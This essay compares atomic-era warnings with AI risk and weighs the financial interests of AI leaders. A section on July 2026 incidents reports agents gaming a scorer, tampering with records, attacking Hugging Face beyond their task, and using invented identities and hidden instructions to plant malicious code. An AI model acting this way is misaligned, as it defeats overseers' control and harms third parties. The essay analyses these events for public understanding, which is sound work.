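Other dangers in the atomic programme were real. A lump of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction on its own may sustain one when surrounded by material that reflects escaping neutrons back into it. Scientists at Los Alamos placed this material around a bomb core by hand to test how much would bring the core to the edge of a chain reaction.

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core, with only a guard present. His instruments showed that the next brick would set off a runaway reaction. As he pulled it away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the middle of the pile. He pushed it off and took the pile apart, but he had received a fatal dose of radiation and died within a month.

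*The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) describes how the same core killed Louis Slotin nine months later. Slotin was showing colleagues how he did such experiments, using the tip of a screwdriver to keep two beryllium shells from closing around the plutonium. When the screwdriver slipped, the people in the room saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat before Slotin knocked the shells apart with his hands. He died nine days later, though the reaction had released only about as much energy as 23 grams of TNT.

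Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* reproduces two letters by Philip Morrison, one of the physicists who wrote for *One World or None*. He told a friend that a hasty, barely planned experiment had ended with "the usual slip of the hands", and admitted that they were not quite sure what had stopped the reaction. According to Wellerstein, Patrick Cleary, the guard on duty, did not know what the sphere was and fled when he saw the flash.

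Nobody meant any harm, and none of the materials malfunctioned. Plutonium normally undergoes a chain reaction when enough neutrons return to it. Los Alamos responded by having people run such experiments by remote control.

Other laboratories had similar accidents. In April 1953, at the Soviet weapons laboratory in Sarov, an operator working alone over lunch fitted steel spacers 5 millimetres thick where the plan called for 10. This brought the two parts of the assembly too close together, starting a chain reaction that melted some of the plutonium. An alarm sounded, the operator pressed a button to lower one part, and the reaction stopped. Most such accidents in nuclear processing plants happened in the busiest years of the Cold War, when managers put production first. The bomb's builders therefore had experience of both accidents and misuse, and of rivalry that made both more likely.

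### What a bomb cannot do

The atomic scientists had no experience with a technology that pursued an aim. A chain reaction in a bomb is over before anyone could try to stop it, but no chain reaction can respond to people who interfere with it. The button at Sarov worked because nothing in the assembly resisted it, and it would have worked just as well the next time.

An AI agent can respond to the safeguards placed on it. It can do this without feelings or a will to survive, as long as it has a target, keeps trying different actions until one seems to reach it, and treats obstacles as problems to solve. Such an agent may find a way around a safeguard because the safeguard blocks its way to the target.

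The dangers that adapted in the atomic age were people and governments. The Soviet Union overcame American secrecy, as Franck's group had expected. But governments can threaten or bargain with a rival because they know roughly what it fears and wants. If an AI system pursued an aim that nobody gave it, its operators might not know what the aim was.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 give the best evidence so far of how agents behave when something blocks their task. In one, the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got into a target program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two outside researchers from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.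 They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use did not let anyone into the program. They tried to fool the automated scorer instead. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking in. But their working notes show that they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject flags obtained this way. So they tried to alter the records, tamper with the target programs and find out how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face, which their notes show they recognised as outside their task, grew out of that search.

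The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to learn something useful to the group. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 7% of the records the researchers examined contained commands disguised as different commands, though only on a small scale. There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

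OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI wrote that its models, running under reduced safeguards, had also compromised some of the company's own research systems. It described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, discovered an incident in its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because one agent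 left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent malicious files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them.

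The day before this activity began, Anthropic published a system card for another model, Claude Opus 5. The card reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5 and repeated Anthropic's earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The assessment could still be right for Fable 5, because risk depends on what a model could do in ordinary use as well as on how it behaves in a permissive test. But the incident suggests that people should be cautious about applying a low rating to the same model with its safeguards turned off.

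### Loss of control or faulty tests

These incidents could be early signs of loss of control. The agents worked around obstacles people had put in their way, and some concealed what they were doing, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

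They could also have resulted from badly designed tests that caused limited harm. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise within the rules. None of the agents broke out of the isolated machines they ran on. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert.

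Bad test design explains much of the agents' misbehavior, but not all of it. In some of AISI's runs, an agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI is also uncertain how far the agents treated the people they contacted as real rather than as part of a fictional exercise. If they took it all for fiction, the deception is less sinister, but an agent that cannot tell an exercise from the real world is still a concern.

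Slotin's experiment was also badly designed, but the plutonium was still dangerous. Remote control was a lasting solution because the same physics applied to every later core. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These sensible measures may well be enough for current models, but a more capable agent might find a route that the testers have not thought of. AISI itself says that in several cases human vigilance was the only thing that made the difference between failure and success.

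Both incidents count as misalignment, which is what OpenAI calls its own, but neither shows a system that people couldn't stop. At AISI, people stopped the agents. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Someone at OpenAI may have ended them, or they may have run out of time.

*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the safety worries "made up". The dispute followed a claim by an Anthropic whistleblower that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. Huang has a case if he was rejecting that forecast, because getting from the July incidents to human extinction within four years requires a great many assumptions. But he is wrong if he meant that the worry about agents escaping their instructions is made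 up, because the agents' messages exist and a real person had to turn down the malicious code.

CISAC had made a more careful objection before these incidents. It does not deny that AI could do serious damage, but argues that the damage would look less like nuclear war than nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. AI would disrupt many systems at once, and the effects would spread in complicated and uncertain ways. Its examples are disinformation that destroys trust, recommendation algorithms that deepen political divisions, and fake media that make people doubt what is real. In these cases there may be no moment when anyone realises the catastrophe has begun.

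Harm from AI systems could build up over years and still include sudden failures. Even without a single rogue machine, people could lose control gradually by handing over more and more work until they no longer understood enough to take it back. The July incidents show that agents can also act quickly within a computer network. The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of the 11th about 700 agents were attacking another company.

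Scientists described nuclear winter only in the early 1980s, nearly forty years after Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues had not mentioned it, though their forecasts were otherwise good. Experts who correctly identify one danger can miss another that follows from it. AI's builders may be doing the same, so their warnings could omit dangers as well as exaggerate them.

### What the promised abundance depends on

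The difference between a bomb and an agent affects the promises even more than the warnings. The hope for atomic plenty relied on an argument like this:

1. Nuclear power stations could supply cheap energy without exploding like bombs.
2. The catastrophe people feared most would come from a decision to use atomic bombs in war.
3. Power stations could not make that decision.
4. Therefore people could enjoy the benefits safely if they refrained from war and kept nuclear fuel out of bombs.

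The promise of AI abundance needs a different argument:

1. The abundance will come from AI systems that do long and difficult work with little supervision.
2. Those systems might pursue aims that nobody intended, and might work around attempts to stop them.
3. People cannot rely on the work of systems that they cannot correct or stop.
4. Therefore the promise holds only if people can keep such systems under control.

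The atomic danger came from governments and the abundance from power stations, whereas the same AI system may be the source of both. International peace would not be enough to secure AI abundance, because an agent could still go wrong even if no one wished anyone else harm.

Atomic power also depended on control, but its builders had solved the basic problem of control before atomic plenty was promised. In December 1942, Fermi showed with the first reactor that people could start a chain reaction, hold it steady and stop it. Later engineers had to do this reliably on a large scale, and sometimes they failed. The operators at Chernobyl lost control of a chain reaction in peacetime, so power stations were not harmless. But a reactor has no aims that could lead it to evade its operators' control.

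The first premise is also open to question. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold can deliver some benefits without acting on their own, and people could use general models as assistants and check each step. Abundance would then depend less on controlling the systems, but there would be less of it, because people have limited attention for checking. An agent is valuable to a business partly because nobody has to watch it, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

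Someone might also reject the third premise because people already depend on companies and officials they do not fully control. But customers can correct a company by leaving it, and courts can correct it by punishing it. Imperfect control may be good enough for most purposes. The argument requires only that people be able to notice a serious failure and do something about it, not that every agent obey every instruction.

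AI leaders can consistently warn about losing control of AI and promise abundance, as long as they make the promise conditional on people controlling AI. Altman sometimes does, as when he spoke of the prize for getting AI right. But an unconditional prediction that everyone will get "better stuff" is hard to reconcile with a serious warning about losing control. Anyone who accepts a 25% chance of civilisational collapse, the upper figure that an interviewer put to Amodei, cannot consistently give lasting abundance more than a 75% chance.

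### If misuse is still the larger risk

A reader could accept all this and still expect most of the harm to come from people. Misuse requires only a capable model and someone willing to abuse it, while loss of control requires a capable model to have an aim nobody intended and everyone who might have noticed to miss it. There are plenty of criminals, and Mythos 5.1 could already turn known browser crashes into working exploits when its testers asked. The agents in July, by contrast, were mostly trying to pass a test.

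For now, human misuse seems the greater danger, although nobody has good figures for comparing the two risks. If so, AI is closer to the atomic case than the objection implies. Warnings about hackers and biological weapons resemble those in *One World or None*, which concerned what people would do with a weapon that worked. One difference is that many more people have to refrain from misusing AI, because anyone with an internet connection can use some form of frontier AI, while only nine governments have nuclear weapons.

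But the promise of abundance would still depend on control. An airline may worry more about hijackers than about faulty steering, but it still cannot carry passengers in planes that do not steer. The share of total risk that comes from misalignment affects how worried people should be and where they should spend their money, but not what agents must be like for people to leave them most of the world's work.

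The two risks can also overlap. If a criminal used an agent to attack one company and it also attacked several others without being told to, that would be both misuse and misalignment. Many protections, such as monitoring agents and limiting their internet access, help against both.

Other remedies reduce one danger and increase the other. A system that carried out its owner's instructions would remove much of the fear of misalignment and would suit the work that Altman and Amodei promise. It would also suit a government that wanted to use AI to seize or keep power, a danger Amodei has described, because such a government would have less need of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Developers therefore try to build models that follow most instructions and refuse some, which means deciding whose instructions count. Better control of the technology would not settle that question,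 nor would it have answered the fears of Franck's group, which concerned a bomb that would do exactly what its designers intended.

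## How money at stake changes the weight of a warning or a promise

Nobody can calculate how likely people are to lose control of a frontier model, so most of the public has to judge the danger partly by who is warning of it. The credibility argument depends on AI's builders having as little to gain from exaggerating as the physicists had. Hardly any of the physicists owned anything their words could make more valuable, while Amodei's shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion in November 2026.

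### How an interest weakens a statement

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. A listener who knows nothing else about a technology should put the chance that it is dangerous at 10%. An engineer with nothing to gain warns about 90 of the 100 dangerous technologies and, by honest mistake, 270 of the 900 safe ones. He is therefore three times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology (90%) as about a safe one (30%). Of his 360 warnings, 90 are right, so anyone who hears one should raise their estimate from 10% to 25%.

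A second engineer profits from alarm, perhaps because she sells protection against the danger. Like the first, she warns about 90 of the 100 dangerous technologies, but she also warns about 675 of the 900 safe ones. She is therefore only 1.2 times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one. Of her 765 warnings, 90 are right, so a warning from her should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 12%. She may understand the technology as well as the first engineer does, but the listener learns little from her warning because she would probably have given it even if the technology were safe.

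If a speaker warned about every technology, her warnings would be no evidence of danger, and a listener who put the danger at 10% would have no reason to move from there, even down to 5%. A speaker's profit from a warning doesn't show that the danger is unreal, though people who point out the profit often conclude that it does.

Promises work the same way. A chief executive who is selling shares will describe a bright future whether or not one is coming, because investors pay more for a company that seems to have one. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei saying, in Anthropic's video for prospective investors, that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if people got it right. Almost any such video would include a line like that. Someone who wants to know what AI will do for medicine should look at evidence such as AlphaFold's record and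 not change their estimate because of the video.

It is harder to judge how much to discount a warning than a promise, because a company can lose or gain by a warning. It may frighten customers, invite regulation and give evidence to people who later sue. Courts sometimes give special weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, since people seldom make one unless they believe it. But a warning that a product could end civilisation also suggests that the product could do the work of whole office departments, which may attract investors.

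The number of people giving a warning matters only if they reached it separately. If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and each warning is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the first warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25% and a second, independent one should raise it to 50%. If the second speaker is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 25%.

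### What the atomic scientists earned

The American government paid for the bomb, mostly through contracts with universities and companies, and the scientists drew salaries. Los Alamos generally based academics' pay on what they had earned at their universities. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, agreed to be reimbursed for its costs and paid a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War.

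The scientists did not own their wartime inventions either. The Manhattan Project had its own patent office, which secretly filed some 2,000 applications. Inventors signed their rights over to the government, usually for one dollar.

Szilard fought this arrangement. He had applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and two years later he gave it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. Before the government took over the research, he worked with Enrico Fermi in New York on the design of a reactor, much of the time without pay. He argued that his inventions from that period belonged to him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and distrusted him, insisted that he hand them over. Szilard agreed in December 1943 for about $15,000, roughly enough to cover his unpaid work and legal costs.

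The physicist with whom Amodei identifies had a financial claim on atomic energy and haggled over it, but he gave it up a year and a half before he signed the Franck Report.

Fermi and his colleagues from Rome did better. In 1934 they discovered that slowed neutrons are much more effective at making elements radioactive, and they patented the process before the war. American reactors depended on it. In 1953, after years of argument, the government paid $300,000 to settle their claim, which came to a few tens of thousands of dollars for each inventor after costs. In the mid-1950s Seaborg and three colleagues received $400,000 for their patents on plutonium. An equal share of $100,000 would be worth a little over a million dollars today.

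These were substantial sums for professors, but the government was paying for inventions it had already used. Neither group would have received more for exaggerating the bomb's danger. The patents therefore hardly changed how much more likely the scientists were to warn if the danger was real than if it was not.

Physicists could gain more than money. Hiroshima made them famous, and officials who had rarely consulted them now asked for their advice. By the end of the 1940s the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the federal money for university research in the physical sciences. A physicist who told the public that the atom would decide the fate of the world was also explaining why his field mattered. The scientists also had personal reasons to campaign against secrecy. They wanted to publish and talk to colleagues abroad, and a bill before Congress in 1945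 threatened long prison terms for breaches of security.

Warning could also damage a physicist's career. Nautilus notes that Oppenheimer fiercely opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Five years later, partly because of that opposition, he lost the security clearance he needed to advise the government. On the whole, the physicists were about as disinterested as experts on a new weapon are likely to be, since they had only a modest interest in seeming important and ran a real risk of being thought disloyal.

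### An agency that promoted and regulated

The people who promised atomic plenty had an interest in the industry's success. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of helping the new industry grow and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license. As the Commission's chairman, Strauss was supposed to help the industry grow, so he had a reason to want it to succeed even without owning reactor shares.

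The effect of the double task is clearest in how the Commission handled bad news. In March 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident the laboratory could plausibly imagine at a large reactor. Brookhaven estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, though the Commission considered such an accident extremely unlikely. In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven's scientists repeated the study for the bigger reactors that companies were then planning, and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The Commission told Congress in general terms that the damage could be greater than in the first study, but did not publish the new figures until 1973.

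Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1960s, may sincerely have thought the figures were misleading because they didn't account for how unlikely the accident was. Still, a regulator with no duty to promote reactors would have had less reason to withhold them. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and made a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for reactor safety.

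Reactor companies also had reason to reassure the public, but they were more candid when their own money was at risk. In the mid-1950s Westinghouse and General Electric made clear that they would stop building power stations if a single accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers offered a total of about $60 million of cover for each reactor, less than 1% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The Price–Anderson Act of September 1957 added up to $500 million from the government and capped the total that victims could claim at $560 million. In Brookhaven's worst case, that would have paid eight cents for every dollar of property damage, with nothing left for the dead and injured.

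When a company calls its reactors safe but refuses to build them without a limit on its liability, the refusal is better evidence about the risk than the claim, because the company was prepared to lose business over it. The refusal shows that nobody with money at risk was willing to treat the chance of a disaster as zero. It does not prove that the engineers expected one, since a careful board will want protection against even a one-in-a-million loss if that loss exceeds everything the company owns.

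### What the AI leaders hold

AI leaders resemble the reactor companies more than the physicists, though they differ a good deal from one another.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a record for any company. The total rose to about $93.5 billion once the banks running the sale had bought more shares. Amodei and his six co-founders each hold between 237 million and 241 million shares. Each also sold about 3.4 million in the offering for roughly $280 million.

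The share counts come from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so they are more reliable than most figures about AI leaders' wealth. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* estimates from the same filing that the company had about 16.9 billion shares before the offering. Amodei owns roughly 1.3% of Anthropic once the new shares are included.

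Even a small percentage of such a large company gives a founder a strong interest in its share price. The price closed at about $97 on the first day and had fallen to $85 by the following afternoon, as technology shares fell generally. That took nearly $3 billion off each founder's holding, ten times what each had just received in cash. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the founders cannot sell more shares for up to a year, so they still need the price to hold up.

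All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, but *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing calls the pledges voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open. A founder could also give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. If Amodei keeps his word, he will be left with about $4 billion at November's price. The pledge makes it less plausible that he is after personal luxury, but it does much less to remove his interest in the share price, since his charities will also receive more if the price is high.

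Altman's position is odder because he took no shares in OpenAI when it was set up. Late in 2026 he told a New York Times conference that he should have listened to his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had urged him to take some. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts Altman's reported salary at about $76,000 a year and Brockman's stake at nearly $30 billion. Altman had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that doing without equity was a "big trust-destroying thing". His money comes mainly from other investments, including the payments company Stripe and Helion, which is trying to generate electricity by fusion. Helion could gain a great deal if AI keeps needing more power, so Altman has a financial interest in the boom even without OpenAI shares.

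Altman also has to raise money for OpenAI. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports the company's preliminary filing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic (2026) announced its own. Altman published a long post alongside the filing, arguing that many people should share in AI instead of a few companies or governments controlling it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI then postponed the offering. In November Brockman said at a conference that he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026), but the company has not committed to a date.

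Elon Musk has by far the largest stake. His AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June. According to a filing, he held 48.4% of SpaceX on 30 June, with over 82% of the votes. That holding was worth more than $900 billion at August prices (The Standard, *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*, 2026). About a fifth of the shares become fully his only if the company meets certain targets, which include valuations of several trillion dollars, data centres in space and a settlement of a million people on Mars (Asianet Newsable, *SpaceX Stock Rises Overnight*). Few people can ever have had a stronger reason to make the future sound enormous. Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise to give away most of one's wealth, in 2012, and Altman signed it in 2024.

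Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported $650 million. In August 2026 he stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He presumably owns Alphabet shares, but Alphabet also earns money from advertising and other businesses, so his fortune should depend less than Amodei's on what people think of AI. He hopes to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, so he has some interest in the promise of cures.

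Money does not explain everything these men say. If it did, those with more shares would promise more. Musk fits that pattern, but Altman does not. He borrowed Strauss's slogan without owning any of OpenAI, and Strauss had no shares in what he was promoting either. A person can also want an enterprise to succeed because he runs it, believes in it or will be famous if it works, and listeners who check only for equity will miss these interests.

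### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus it made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The founders' letter to investors comes very close to the consistency argument. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes their view that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

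The risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words and that of Meta, Facebook's owner, at 15,600 when it went public. But the second-longest list in that comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and hardly anyone thinks those are nearly as likely as AI to end the world. Lawyers write long lists because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, while an extra page costs almost nothing. A company would probably mention catastrophe in its prospectus whether its managers thought the chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

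Some of the details are more informative than the headline, because they could put customers off and a lawyer could have found blander words. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting round safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a passage warning that a catastrophic incident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover it. Westinghouse could have said the same about reactors in 1956, but the reactor companies held back until Congress protected them, whereas Anthropic went ahead with its sale.

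Critics complain that even these pages are too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), an independent writer who follows AI companies closely, says that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's managers believed that talk of doom would hurt the share price, which counts against the view that they talk about doom to raise it.

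The share price does not show how investors weighed Anthropic's warnings. The company sold its shares above its initial range of $70 to $78, so the warnings did not ruin the sale. But investors may have ignored them, taken them as a sign of a powerful product, or paid less than they otherwise would have. David Hsu of the Wharton business school, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety.

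### The charge that doom is marketing

Many people suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, finds it "obnoxious" that AI's founders are worried only now, after their shares have made them billionaires. In *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026), he asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He does not deny the danger, and he wants regulation, but he objects that a few people collect the gains while everyone else bears the risk.

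Others think the warnings are meant to burden competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. If, for example, every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety audit, Anthropic could cover it with about an hour and a half of its third-quarter 2026 revenue, while a small start-up might have to close. Rules on who may use a model would be even harder on companies that release open-weight models, because they cannot control a model after people have downloaded it. Martindale reports that supporters of open-weight AI were much less keen on outside governance than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

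A rule can suit a large company and still be a good rule. But someone who sincerely feared the technology would ask for much the same things as someone who wanted to protect a lead, so the request alone is little evidence of motive. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A frightened person would want that, since slowing down alone might just let somebody else get there first, but so would a company near the front.

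The people who dismiss the warnings also have interests at stake. When Jensen Huang called the worries "made up", he was running Nvidia, which sells the chips most frontier models run on and would have lost sales in a slowdown. (Nvidia later joined other technology companies in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the offering.) The American president and the Chinese authorities, who both called the concerns fearmongering, each want their own country to lead. Listeners should give equally little weight to warnings and denials that the speaker would have made whether or not the danger was real.

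The marketing charge can take a weak form, that companies use fear to sell, or a strong one, that they invented the fear in order to sell. The dates count against the strong form, because people with no product to sell voiced the fear decades before today's AI companies existed. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine cleverer than people would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine told them how to keep it under control.

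The leaders also began to voice concern about AI early. Musk called it humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on AI accidents, five years before Anthropic was founded, though the paper dealt with problems such as cleaning robots knocking things over, not extinction. So Galloway is wrong if he means that the founders began to worry only once they were rich.

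But these early warnings were partly connected to the companies that followed. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google had better do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The fear was a reason to start OpenAI, and it later helped to recruit staff and donors. Most likely, the leaders believe what they say about danger and have also found it useful to say. This doesn't rule out the weaker charge, since a sincere person can still exaggerate or choose the warnings that suit him.

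### Warnings from people with less to gain

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months to speak publicly. In a post that Nautilus quotes, he said that AI's developers "earnestly believe it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon's claim was the one Huang had dismissed.

Technology companies usually give employees their shares gradually, and often give none in the first year. Someone who leaves after four months, shortly before a record share offering, normally gives up a good deal of money. Coxon's resignation is therefore better evidence than the post that Coxon believed the warning, since a person who thought the danger was a sales pitch would probably not have given up so much money to repeat it. However, Coxon did gain attention and perhaps a future as a campaigner.

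Coxon gave evidence about his colleagues' beliefs, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger still worked for the company, and its share sale was two months away. A marketing department might have let him say the product was powerful, but it would surely not have wanted him to say that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling the product's successors.

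Drake Thomas, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a one-percentage-point better chance of survival. This is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because nobody had offered Thomas that trade and he gave up nothing by writing this. Most people would give up their savings to avoid a 1% chance of everyone's death if they believed the trade was real. Still, his statement suggests that he believes the danger is real.

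Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when it published its prospectus, where it warned that the dispute could drive customers away. Because the refusal put revenue at risk, it is fairly strong evidence that the company's leaders mean what they say about governments abusing AI, but it has little bearing on whether they are right about machines that escape control. On the day of the listing Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to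 compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had already shown that he could resist political pressure, but shareholders have not yet had time to apply business pressure.

The warnings least influenced by shareholdings come from people outside the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career as a university professor in Montreal. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Like the physicists of 1945, they have some interests of their own. Hinton made money at Google and is now famous partly for his warnings, and Bengio runs a non-profit that depends on donors who share his fears. But neither stands to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on whether the public thinks AI is all-powerful or harmless.

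Hinton and Bengio are limited as witnesses because they do not work with the newest models before release, and the people who do usually own shares in the companies that build them. It was easier to be both informed and independent in the Manhattan Project, because a physicist could know the bomb's yield without having a financial stake in it. Someone judging AI today often has to combine the testimony of insiders who have a financial interest with that of independent outsiders who know less.

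These people did not form their views independently. Hubinger, Thomas and Coxon worked at the same company, and all three learned the case for worry from a fairly small literature to which Hinton and Bengio also contributed. Ten signatures from such a group are therefore much weaker evidence than ten people reaching the same conclusion separately.

They also disagree about how great the danger is. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, and said he did not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% until the matter was settled. Hubinger's figure was a minimum, so the two estimates do not strictly conflict. The resignations and the offers to burn shares are good evidence that such people are sincere, but a listener cannot tell from them whether 10% or 50% is closer to the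 truth.

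## Who had the power to act on the warnings

Evan Hubinger can say that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, but he cannot order the company to stop training models. Amodei can give that order, although his board could overrule him. An adviser who warns of a danger has to persuade someone else to act, so listeners mostly need to judge whether he is right. A decision-maker who warns about his own product also has to explain why he is still making it.

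Nearly all the atomic scientists' warnings came from advisers, though the scientists could make a few decisions themselves, mainly about what to publish and whether to stay.

### What the atomic scientists could change

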